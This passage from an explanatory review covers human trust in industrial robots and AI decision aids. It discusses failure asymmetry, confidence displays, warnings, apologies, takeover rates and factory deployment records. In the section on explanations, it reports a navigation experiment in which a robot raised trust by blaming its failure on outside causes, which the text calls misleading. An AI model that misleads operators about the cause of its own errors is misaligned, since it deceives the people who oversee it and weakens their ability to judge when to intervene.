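Yang and colleagues tested whether failures still affect trust more than successes when failures are more frequent. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them to pick out the ones they had seen. After each person's initial choice, a decision aid recommended an answer. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90% of cases, depending on the group, and participants rated their trust in it after each of 40 trials. Failures still had a larger effect on trust than successes.

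The size of each change in trust also depended on the participant's own answers, which the aid did not control. A failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a success raised it more when the participant had initially chosen the wrong picture. On a production line, operators might therefore lose less trust in a robot arm after a bad insertion that they correct than after an identical one that ruins the board. The task otherwise had little in common with supervising a robot, and nobody in the experiment could be hurt.

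Trust can rise over time even if each failure affects it more than each success. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis for the finding that failures have about 1.5 times the effect of successes. The figure is only a rough guide, because the paper says the meta-analysis covered 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. If it is accurate, gains and losses in trust balance when the machine succeeds 60% of the time. At a 90% success rate, nine successes together raise trust six times as much as the one failure lowers it.

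The same pattern appeared in Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams, where each failure affected trust more than each success, but failures had a smaller total effect than successes in every scenario. A simulation can't establish how people behave, but this one shows that the two results are compatible. The saying that trust is slow to build and quick to lose fairly describes the effect of single events, but it is a poor guide to how much operators will trust a machine that rarely fails.

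The calculation also weights every failure equally, and some evidence suggests that trust falls much faster once reliability drops below a certain level. Lee and See list estimates of that level ranging from 60 to 90%, depending on the system, so no single figure can serve as a general minimum for reliability.

### Experiments with physical robots

When an operator sees a robot leave its path, the timing of the error affects trust. Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, had people drive a mobile robot through a slalom course. Participants could steer or let the robot drive itself, and its reliability dropped at different points in the run. Their reports during the run showed that early drops in reliability clearly lowered trust. Questionnaires at the end largely failed to capture this effect because trust had changed again by then.

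Lee and See describe a similar effect of early experience in research on driver information. When a system started out unreliable and then improved, people continued to trust and use it less. They were more forgiving when it started out reliable and got worse. Guo and Yang's model leaves out part of this pattern because its final level of trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order.

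In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found that people may follow a robot even after seeing it fail. A robot guided each participant to a room, and it guided about half of them badly. Later, an alarm went off and smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed participants away from the marked exit they had entered through, and all 26 followed its directions.

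That result measures reliance, which is not the same as trust. Participants may have thought that an emergency robot knew of a better exit, or that the experimenters wanted them to follow it, and they had little time to think. In a later experiment by the same group, people chose whether to use a robot's guidance in a virtual maze. Bad guidance in the first round cut their reported trust by about half, and trust was closely related to whether they used the robot again. The virtual maze posed no danger and gave people a clear second choice. Both results make sense if people learn from a robot's mistakes but don't always act on what they have learned when under pressure.

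An industrial collaborative robot, or cobot, shares a workspace with a person and may touch them. Most models of trust leave out such physical work, as Krüger and Prilla pointed out in 2024 in a passage that Kalluri quotes. The omission matters because the operator has to judge both whether the cobot will do the job and whether it will keep clear of their hands. If a cobot slows down near people, operators may trust it more on safety but less on productivity. The results from the pasteurisation plant apply only to trust in productivity, because nobody there could get hurt.

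### When the machine learns

Past performance is a good guide to how a fixed controller will perform, but it can mislead an operator after an update. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, so after 30 successes with the old policy, the new policy's first failure would lower predicted trust by only 0.05.

One remedy is to give less weight to experience with earlier versions. If an update halves both counts in that example, trust stays at 0.94, but one failure now lowers it to 0.85 instead of 0.89. The operator still expects the new version to be about as good as the old one but is quicker to change their mind. The right discount depends on how much an update can change the policy, which engineers can estimate by testing successive versions on the same parts.

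If engineers update a policy after every five attempts, the operator has little evidence about any one version. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of five successes in a row, and one that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance, so a perfect run does little to distinguish them. Trust that lags too far behind changes in the policy also acts as a delay in the operator's own loop, as Lee and See point out, and can make reliance unstable. The operator may avoid a policy that engineers have already fixed, then come to rely on it just as an update makes it worse.

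The driver-information results suggest that the direction of change also affects trust. A robot that learns on the line performs poorly at first and then improves, and people who saw performance change in that order trusted the system too little. People were more forgiving when a reliable system got worse, which is more dangerous because a robot can deteriorate in this way after a bad update. These are inferences from systems that did not learn, so operators might respond differently to a learned controller, especially if they know when it has been updated.

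Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question trust calibration, which they argue requires a stable reference point and a way to judge whether the machine was right. For cable insertion, the second requirement is easy to meet because inspection can show whether the cable is fully seated. Updating the machine undermines the first because it changes the reliability that trust is supposed to match. Calibration still makes sense, but only for a stated version of the machine and type of task.

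Teaching a machine may raise or lower an operator's trust in it. An operator who has corrected an arm for hours knows its weak points better than a newcomer, but may also be proud of it or see their own mistakes in its movements. In an older experiment that Lee and See review, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. This suggests that a policy cloned from an operator's demonstrations would not automatically earn the operator's trust. However, the experiment did not test how deliberately teaching a machine and watching it improve affects trust.

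The operator's sense of responsibility could also matter. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let people delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same program ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when people thought they were delegating to a machine. Lee and See suggest that operators may feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a human partner. Someone who has taught a robot might feel even more responsible for its errors and so watch it more closely.

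*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes robots that learn to handle new conditions when a supervisor takes over. The robots also estimate the supervisor's trust and change their behaviour to regain lost trust. Xu tested these abilities with drones, wheeled robots and self-driving cars. Operators may find such a robot harder to judge, because it can become more cautious after learning something new or simply after a takeover.

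Researchers could isolate the effect of teaching on trust by training one policy with one group of operators and giving an identical copy to a second group who had never taught it. Both groups would see the same attempts, including the same failures, so the robot's performance could not explain any difference in trust. Comparing people who taught their own robots with people who used a factory-trained one would not isolate this effect, because the robots would also differ.

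### Measuring trust

**Questionnaires** are the most direct measure, since trust is a belief. But they interrupt the work, and Desai and colleagues found that the timing of the questions affects the answers. The meaning of the answers is also uncertain. Muir and Moray asked operators about several aspects of the pump. Overall trust was most closely related at first to faith that the pump would cope with future situations, later to its dependability, and finally to its predictability. In both of Jieun Lee's replications, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust from the start and at most later stages. With six to twelve people per experiment, chance could easily change the order.

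**Takeover rates** are easy to collect, but they measure reliance rather than trust, and researchers often confuse the two. Benk and Sokol note that studies have used how often people follow a system's advice to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Takeover rates are also a poor guide to trust when operators see no reason to intervene. If a robot arm makes no mistakes all morning, a trusting operator and a suspicious one may both leave it alone.

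Gaze can distinguish those two people. Lee's 1992 thesis based on the pasteurisation experiments, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. But people also look away because something else needs their attention. In experiments that Lee and See review, participants detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed more when they had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. Gaze is therefore most informative when the workload stays the same. It also can't show whether someone looking at the arm would notice an error.

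**Physiological measures** include brain activity, heart activity and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating. They can track changes from moment to moment without anyone questioning the operator. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues caution that their meaning depends heavily on the task, so researchers must either annotate events, which is laborious, or tightly control the conditions. On a factory floor, skin conductance might rise because the arm came close, the operator lifted a heavy motor or the room was hot. Letting a robot change its behaviour based on such a signal alone would be risky.

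For a production line, the most useful approach is probably to collect a short trust rating at fixed times and ask one question about the reason for each takeover. The fixed times matter because ratings collected only after takeovers would come mostly from times when something had gone wrong. Gaze and physiological measures are better suited to experiments, where researchers can control workload and know exactly when the machine made an error.

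### When frequent takeover is sound judgement

An operator whose trust in a machine matches its actual reliability can still be right to take over every time if failures are expensive enough. Suppose an arm succeeds in 95% of insertions and the operator in 99%. A takeover costs €0.60 in labour, and a failed insertion ruins the board. If the board is worth €50, a takeover prevents an average loss of 0.04 × €50, or €2, so the operator should take over. If the board is worth €5, a takeover prevents an average loss of only €0.20, so the operator should leave the arm alone, although their trust in it is the same in both cases.

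Lee and See list influences on reliance besides trust, including workload, perceived risk and the effort of switching. Operators may also accept a temporary loss of performance to find out how a machine behaves. A person may take over from a learned controller to supply training data, even if the policy would have completed the task without help.

Good takeovers can also look unnecessary. Suppose 20 out of every 100 cables are bent, and the policy succeeds with 98% of straight cables but only 60% of bent ones. If the operator takes over for every bent cable, the policy's logged success rate will be 98% of the attempts it completed, with the operator intervening in one attempt out of five. A manager reading the log could easily mistake this for under-trust, but without the takeovers the policy's success rate would have been about 90%.

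To find out whether takeovers are justified, engineers can let the policy continue in a random sample of the situations where operators would normally step in, using scrap parts and low speeds. If the policy often fails in these trials, the operators are choosing well. If it nearly always succeeds, they are intervening too much, unless the takeovers serve another purpose.

A high takeover rate does not show that operators were right to take over. Lee and Moray's operators who kept manual control until the plant failed would also have had a high rate, and they were wrong to rely on their own control after it had stopped working. A fair check therefore has to measure both how well the operator does after a takeover and how well the machine would have done without one.

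## Experiments on bringing trust into line with reliability

To take over at the right times, an operator needs some idea of when the machine will fail. Researchers have tried to provide this with confidence displays, warnings, practice and apologies. Many of the experiments used decision aids instead of robots. Participants accepted or rejected a program's advice, which resembles choosing whether to take over from a robot arm, but they usually had several seconds to decide.

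### Showing the machine's confidence

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers told them that recommendations with these labels were right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. The researchers had set the program's errors to match those figures.

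Students were less likely to accept recommendations labelled lower confidence, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. They rejected 74% of the wrong ones, compared with 64% at higher confidence, and accepted 87% of the correct ones, compared with 91%. Students with labels were no better than students without them at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and the two groups reported about the same trust.

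One reason may be that the labels could not have improved accuracy much. Students chose correctly about 83% of the time in practice trials without the program. If they had accepted every high-confidence recommendation and worked out the rest alone, they would have reached about 86%. Both groups already got about 84 or 85% right.

Pilots benefited more in an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reports that pilots who saw constantly updated confidence levels for a system's advice about icing made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the system's overall reliability. But Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

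Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a display that showed the factors the program had considered and how each one changed a vehicle's score. With this display, students accepted 91% of correct recommendations, compared with 86% without it, and they decided faster and reported more trust. They rejected wrong recommendations about as often as before, although they could have spotted many errors by noticing that a factor was missing from the screen. A similar display for the cable arm could mark the detected hole on the camera image, but the operator would still have to check that the mark was in the right place.

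Another approach is to tell people what kind of mistake to expect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew how a target-recognition system tended to err trusted it more than people who didn't. The higher trust is an improvement only if the uninformed group trusted the system too little.

### When 95% means 80%

Suppose a display shows the cable arm's confidence before each of 1,000 insertions, and the operator takes over whenever it falls below 90%. For 900 insertions the display shows 95%, but the policy succeeds in only 80% of them, so it fails 180 times. For the other 100 it shows 70%, and the policy would succeed in half on its own, so it would fail 50 times. The operator takes over only in the second group and so misses 180 of the 230 failures, or 78%.

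Correcting the number would not be enough, because the display also has to separate likely successes from likely failures. If it showed 80% for all of those 900 insertions, an operator with the same rule would take over every time, and the arm would do no work. Suppose instead that 720 of the 900 have a 95% chance of success, the other 180 have a 20% chance, and the display shows which are which. The operator then takes over 280 times in all and misses only 36 of the failures, or 16%.

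Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people are affected when a program's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. The 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the program's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The program was right 70% of the time for all groups, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80%, depending on the group.

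When the program displayed an inflated confidence of 80%, the rate of misuse (adopting wrong advice) was 41%, compared with 28% when the displayed confidence was accurate. The advice improved participants' accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 12. An understated confidence of 60% was just as harmful, because people rejected more correct advice. Only 26% of participants shown the inflated figures recognised them as too high, and this group's trust in the program did not differ significantly from that of the group shown accurate figures.

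A robot policy's confidence can differ widely from its actual success rate. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested 22 combinations of model and task set in simulation, measuring confidence by the probabilities each network assigned to its chosen movements. The average gap between confidence and actual success ranged from about 5 to 38 percentage points. The policy with the largest gap succeeded in only 53% of attempts. Another policy succeeded in 97% and still had a gap of 16 points, which must have been mostly under-confidence because it rarely failed. An operator who relied on that policy's confidence scores would take over needlessly.

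The network's confidence was most accurate about halfway through an attempt. Near the end, it could stay high after a failure the robot could no longer repair, because it reflects how strongly the network favours one next movement, not whether the task can still succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) describes the same problem after a missed grasp. One remedy is to record attempts with known outcomes and fit a curve that converts confidence into observed success rates.

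*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a display can still be useless after such a correction. In its simulations, a predictor that always gave the policy's average success rate had an average error of only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the paper's own method. But the constant prediction could not distinguish failures from successes. It scored 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, while the paper's method scored 0.88. A factory should therefore ask a supplier for both the average error and the separation score.

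### Warnings when reliance looks wrong

An operator may ignore a display that is always on. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, instead warned participants only when they seemed to rely too much on a machine. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a storm began, then 50% of the time. People who inspected the photographs themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time.

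The software gave a warning if a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. One group saw the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." Other groups saw a warning sign or a cartoon drone, or heard a falling tone.

| During the storm | No warning | Written warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoints inspected manually | 22% | 63% |
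| Correct inspections | 60% | 72% |

All groups saw an on-screen indicator of the drone's current reliability. Without a warning, participants barely changed their behaviour when reliability dropped. The written message significantly improved their ability to tell potholes from intact road. The gain in correct inspections was not statistically significant across the five groups. However, it is close to what the extra manual inspections should have produced, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

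Okamura and Yamada analysed 116 of their 194 participants, excluding those who had strayed off the route and run out of time. They inferred over-trust from people's choices, so the result concerns reliance. Participants may have obeyed the message without changing their opinion of the drone. The researchers did not test whether people returned to automatic inspection once the weather improved.

Using their method requires knowing when the person would do better than the machine. The researchers could set these conditions in a simulation, but a factory has to estimate them for each type of part. Warnings also take up the operator's attention. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a system that limits this burden by predicting how a cue will affect reliance before deciding whether to show it.

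### Letting the machine ask for help

If a robot asks for help when its confidence is low, the operator does not have to monitor a confidence score. Huang and colleagues tested this approach in 300 simulated attempts, with an expert program as the helper. The robot's success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7% when the expert briefly took over in the 10% of attempts that looked riskiest. It rose only to 89.7% when the expert helped about as often but in randomly chosen attempts.

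The software selected those attempts from complete recordings, so a robot that had to ask for help in time would probably gain less. More help didn't always produce more success, and the success rate was 92.0% with help in 30% of attempts.

Because the helper was a program, the experiment cannot show how requests affect an operator's trust. Operators may start to assume that all is well whenever the arm doesn't ask for help. In the worked example with the inflated display, an arm that asked for help below 90% would not ask before 180 of its 230 failures. Researchers could test whether operators make this assumption by comparing an arm that asks at the right moments with one that asks equally often at random. The important measure would be how often operators catch a failure when the arm has not asked for help.

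### Practice that includes failures

People might judge a machine better if they practised with it and saw its mistakes. Li and colleagues tested a version of this in a second experiment with another 126 participants. After each practice photograph, participants learned whether the answer was right, and after the practice they saw the program's overall performance. The researchers also told them whether the program's confidence was too high, too low or accurate.

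Among people with the over-confident program, 74% recognised that it was over-confident, compared with 26% in the first experiment. They followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their final results did not improve significantly. They trusted both the program's confidence and its answers less, although the answers were still right 70% of the time.

Li and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results cannot separate the effect of seeing failures from that of the explicit warning. They also compared two experiments run one after the other. Still, the result suggests that training should not only teach people to be suspicious. A practice session for the cable arm should include both straight and bent cables, so that operators learn where the policy fails and where they can leave it alone. Trainers could then test operators on new cables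 and count both missed failures and unnecessary takeovers.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could regain trust after an error. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. After a success, it showed a happy face and gave a brief confirmation. After a planned failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

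Participants rated their trust on a 14-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100. The average before they met the robot was 65.3.

| Average trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

People regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the first task and 38% in the second. Their view of the robot as friendly and communicative recovered more than their view of its competence. After one failure, 90% were willing to give the robot another similar task, but only 63% were after two.

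Every participant received the apology, so Naderi and colleagues could not separate its effect from the effects of time or of answering the same questions again. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, for example, users' trust in a grasping device returned to its original level once a period of errors had ended. Naderi and colleagues also did not measure whether participants relied on the robot when they should. Delegating to the robot again is sensible only if it is likely to succeed, and the researchers had scripted its failures.

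In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 online participants checked ten boxes that a simulated warehouse robot had picked. In four groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times. After each error it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. In a fifth group, which served as a control, it made no errors. The researchers concluded that the effect of apologies and denials depends on how far a person sees the robot as having a mind.

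Their outcome was the change in reported trust. But the robot got seven of ten boxes right in all four groups that saw errors, so a successful apology would have created over-trust in a participant whose trust already matched that record. Participants could also check every serial number on a monitor, so they could answer correctly without trusting the robot.

Promises are risky for a machine that may fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a broken promise reduced trust more than no response. Apologies and explanations also lose their effect as failures accumulate, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). This matters for a policy in training, which may make the same error many times in an hour.

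Explanations can raise trust by misleading the operator. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed the failure on outside causes. That explanation would be misleading if the policy was at fault. Telling the operator that the arm often fails with bent cables might restore less trust, but it would help them decide how to handle the next bent cable.

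### Adapting the machine to estimated trust

The robot proposed in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) would try to regain lost trust, as Xu's trust-seeking robots do, but would also try to lower trust that is too high. In assembly, such an arm might slow down after the operator takes over and speed up again when the operator stops intervening.

Takeovers are an unreliable sign of trust, so an arm that adjusts its speed in response to them could speed up when the operator was busy elsewhere, or slow down because the operator was recording training data. Slower movement might also make people more comfortable without improving the insertions.

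Okamura and Yamada's results support adapting to the operator's behaviour, but they adapted only the warnings, not the drone's speed or autonomy. A fair test for assembly would compare an arm that adapts to the operator's trust with one that runs at the same average speed regardless of trust, and would count missed failures and unnecessary takeovers as well as finished parts.

### Higher trust as a measure of success

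Some researchers object to treating higher trust as an improvement in itself. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, regard the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. The experiments support this objection, because changes in trust poorly predicted changes in correct reliance.

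| What the researchers changed | Reported trust | Correct reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle task: showed the program's reasoning | Rose | More correct advice accepted, no clear change in wrong advice rejected |
| Photograph task: overstated confidence | No clear change | More wrong advice adopted |
| Photograph task: feedback and a warning about overstated confidence | Fell | Less wrong advice adopted, more correct advice rejected |
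| Drone task: written warning | Not rated | Better detection of potholes |
| Construction tasks: apology | Partly recovered | Not measured |

The overstated confidence is the most worrying case, since a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the harm. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a similar gap between reported trust and behaviour in a colour-identification task. One group used an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100%, and the other used one whose reliability fell from 100% to 50%. People's reliance followed the change, but reported trust did not differ between the groups.

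Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated is not a reliable way to find out. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, most people who used the over-confident program thought its confidence was about right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used such a self-assessment because the study did not measure how well the system performed.

Raising trust can still help when an operator wastes time by taking over every insertion from an arm that almost never fails. But researchers can call the increase in trust a success only if they also know the arm's failure rate and check that the operator still catches the remaining failures.

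### After a model update

None of these researchers retested a remedy after updating the model. Okamura and Yamada changed the drone's reliability, but a thunderstorm signalled the change. Holland and colleagues varied how often their aid was right, which resembles one effect of an update. Retraining a robot policy can also change which parts it fails on, without any visible change on the factory floor.

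An update can make a confidence display inaccurate even if it improves the policy. Huang and colleagues' method reads signals inside a fixed policy, and retraining would alter those signals. Huang and colleagues also refitted the conversion from signals to probabilities for each set of changed test conditions. Warnings can also become outdated. If an update raises the arm's success rate from 70% to 95% but the software still uses the old figure, it will warn operators against relying on a machine that may now outperform them.

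Engineers can check a display with a modest number of test insertions. Suppose they run 50 insertions for which the new version shows a 95% chance of success, and withdraw the display if six or more fail. They would withdraw it about 95% of the time if the true success rate were 80%, but only about 4% of the time if the display were accurate. This test is practical when engineers release a new version once a day or once a week, but impossible for a robot that keeps learning while it works, as Gu and colleagues' robot does.

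## Evidence from production lines and process plants

In a laboratory, researchers choose when the machine fails, but failures on a production line come from the parts, the equipment and the policy itself. Somebody has to deal with them before work can continue. Kim and colleagues published an unusually detailed record of one production run at the Pohang motor factory of their employer, the robot maker Neuromeka.

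### The motor line in Pohang

The station produced 108 motors, each with three cables, in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages. Solder jammed in its feeder once, and the operator twice forgot to load cables. Judging by the recovery times in the paper, these stoppages took about six minutes in total. The operator also repaired two bad joints by hand, at 47 s each. Unplanned problems therefore required a person about once an hour, but none of these interventions involved steering the arm through a task.

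Human corrections had entered the system earlier, during training. Besides the five corrective episodes for insertion, Kim and colleagues recorded 14 for soldering. The 19 episodes totalled 54 s, compared with about 23 minutes of original demonstrations. Some covered motor positions that the first demonstrations had missed. Others trained the policy to detect when the job was finished, because it sometimes failed to detect that the cable was already in. Without success rates from before and after the corrections, it is impossible to tell how much they contributed.

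The team also tried online reinforcement learning, citing HIL-SERL, but dropped it because it often settled on poor solutions and needed a lot of human intervention during training. Although the recording time was short, development and installation took a year.

In both failed operations, the cable tip landed on the edge of the hole, and the arm kept pushing down until the cable bent and snapped into place. The snap made the cable and gripper vibrate. While the cable was momentarily fully inserted, the policy's estimate of success passed its 95% threshold, so the task scheduler immediately stopped the policy. The cable then settled partway out of the hole.

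After the run, Kim and colleagues required the success signal to last for 0.5 s before the scheduler accepts it. This delay makes the machine more reliable but adds about 1.5 s per motor. They also added checks for missing cables, feeder faults and other problems. When they later tested the system with deliberate faults, the check for bad solder joints detected only 78% of them, so people still have to inspect the motors.

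The paper's headline success rate of 99.4% (95% interval for failures about 0.1 to 2.2%) is per operation, and each motor needs three successful operations. Both bad joints were on black cables, and each motor has only one black cable, so two different motors were affected. The success rate per motor, which is more useful to a factory that ships motors, was therefore 106 out of 108, or 98.1% (95% interval for failures about 0.2 to 6.5%).

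The robot took 159 s to solder each motor when nothing interrupted it, compared with 141 s for experienced workers. Its average over the whole run of 108 motors was 172 s, because the arms slowed or stopped whenever someone came near. The expected gain comes from freeing up the operator, who used to run a coating machine, solder and test in turn, taking 319 s per motor. With the robot soldering in parallel, Kim and colleagues estimate 160 to 176 s for this stage and a gain of about 5% for the whole production process. They based these estimates on measured cycle times, and the factory has not reported the output of a full shift.

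The arms worked without a fence. The outer zone, in which they slow down, extends only 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. A person walking at 1.6 m/s crosses 0.3 m in about 0.2 s, enough time for only two of the monitor's checks. The researchers replayed recordings from ten motors and estimated that their monitor lengthened production by 9%, compared with 23% for a simpler rule that stopped the arms whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table.

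They also calculated the energy with which the arms could hit someone at the reduced speed. It was below the limits they used for the hand, arm and chest, but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends over the table could put their face at that height. Cutting the reduced speed from 70% to 43% of normal would bring the energy down to the limit for the face.

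### A packaging trial that fell short

A trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, was less successful. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe two robot arms that had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the main product, low enough for the box to close. The researchers retrained a large pretrained policy on 2,535 recorded attempts, about ten hours of data, most of it collected on the factory floor over roughly two weeks.

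The final success rate "did not meet expectations", but the paper doesn't state it. Its breakdown of failures implies a rate of at most about 57%, because the robot emptied a bin of 30 bags in each of the two unrestricted trials, and the percentages for each type of error fit 13 failed attempts or a multiple of 13. In 65% of failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, and in 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag.

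In the trial, operators who controlled the arms through a delayed link tended to overcorrect, and their demonstrations became less smooth. This agrees with the laboratory experiments on delay, but Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues report it as a lesson from experience and did not measure it.

Between rounds, the team recorded 242 examples of recovery from errors such as a failed grasp. In each example, an operator steered the robot into the bad position and then out of it. The researchers acknowledge that these positions may differ from the ones the policy gets into by itself, which is the problem DAgger was designed to solve. They recommend letting the policy run until it fails and then handing control to a person, but they had not done so.

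### Humanoid's tests of reinforcement learning

In *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot company Humanoid describes how it trained policies by trial and error on three tasks from its commercial portfolio. The policies were first cloned from human demonstrations, and the robots then practised each task for three to five days.

| Task | Output per hour | Success rate | Robot time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | 291 to 412 rings | 60 to 67% of grasps | 5 days |
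| Handing a bottle to a person | Up 85% | 80 to 98% | 3 days |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | 122 to 279 totes | 78 to 99% | 4 days |

Much of the gain came from running the robot faster. Engineers raised the playback speed of the robot's planned movements, waited for training to correct the resulting errors, and then raised it again. On one task, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 when the robot first ran 25% faster, then recovered. Training only the grasping stage sped up the whole ring task.

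Humanoid's target is 99.9% success. The company argues that more robot time will be enough to reach it, because the real robots' learning curve has so far followed one from simulation that reached 100%. This argument extrapolates over the hardest part of the curve. At 279 totes per hour, a failure rate of about 1% still means roughly three failures an hour. The account doesn't give the number of test attempts, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the success rates are.

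The most useful part of the account for other factories is how Humanoid measured progress. In about 10% of attempts, the robot used the original policy, frozen before the training. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much. Something about the conditions had made the task easier, and the training had not improved the policy.

A factory that lets operators correct a robot could make the same mistake. If a supplier delivers straighter cables in the second week, the success rate will rise, and everyone may credit the corrections. Comparing the old and new policies during the same hours rules out the cables as the cause of any difference.

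**Drift between action chunks.** Humanoid's policy plans two seconds ahead, but the robot carries out only the first 0.2 s before switching to a new plan. To join the plans smoothly, the policy copies the movements already under way into the start of the new plan, a technique similar to real-time chunking. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the movements the robot executed, so nothing kept the copying accurate. Small errors passed from each plan to the next, and the arm not needed for the task slowly drifted. In longer runs, the robot could start to oscillate until training broke down. Adding a penalty for inaccurate copying prevented this.

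An operator who saw the idle arm wander would have had little reason to suspect that the joins between plans were the cause. The problem didn't show up in the task reward at first either.

Humanoid added a reflex to protect the robot's hardware. When a wrist sensor measures a force above a set threshold, the robot stops and plays its recent commands backwards to pull the arm away quickly. The stop also ends the attempt, so the policy loses the reward for finishing, and over time the reflex triggered less often. Retracing the path is safe for people only if nobody has reached into it in the meantime.

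The company Humanoid plans to let robots keep learning at customers' sites. When a supervisor steps in to rescue a robot, the system would record a failure for the policy to avoid. Like Expert Intervention Learning, this plan treats every intervention as a sign that the robot made a mistake. Humanoid has not reported any results from it. The company's test results don't include an intervention rate, because it saw no case in which the robot needed an operator to recover.

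### AgiBot's robots at Longcheer

The best-known factory installation that a developer has linked to learning on the job is from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. In November 2025, The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relayed the company's announcement of a pilot in Nanchang, where its customer Longcheer builds tablets. AgiBot said its robots could learn new skills within "tens of minutes" and then completed 100% of their tasks. In the announcement, it described the conditions as "near-production" and didn't give the number of attempts. AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, led the work on HIL-SERL, but the company didn't say in the announcement whether people corrected the robots during training.

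By the following spring, the robots were loading tablets into test equipment on the main line. AGIBOT (2026) reported up to 310 tablets an hour, a success rate above 99%, more than 140 hours of cumulative operation and less than 4% of time lost to stoppages. The news agency AAP's version of the statement puts the success rate above 99.9%. At the stated 3,000 tablets per shift, a 99% success rate would mean 30 failures, while 99.9% would mean three.

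The company also claims "minimal human intervention" but gives no rate, and the rate can't be worked out from the lost time. A single five-hour breakdown would fit within 4% of 140 hours, but so would 840 stops of 20 s each, or one every ten minutes, which would need very different staffing.

In June 2026, AgiBot livestreamed its robots working on a production line for six days. Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, reports that they handled more than 17,000 tablets with a success rate of 99.99%, which means about two failures. Early on, a robot lost communication with a test machine, and two tablets were stacked together. A person had to sort them out, while the robot moved to another station and resumed work after about two minutes.

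Accounts of the same event disagree on how long the robots ran. Zhang gives working hours of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which would be 66 hours over six days. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight robots running around the clock, or 144 hours, and sorting good tablets from bad with 100% success. AGIBOT's statement on its own site gives about 100 cumulative hours. The sources may have counted hours differently, but the disagreement makes it hard to calculate a failure rate per hour.

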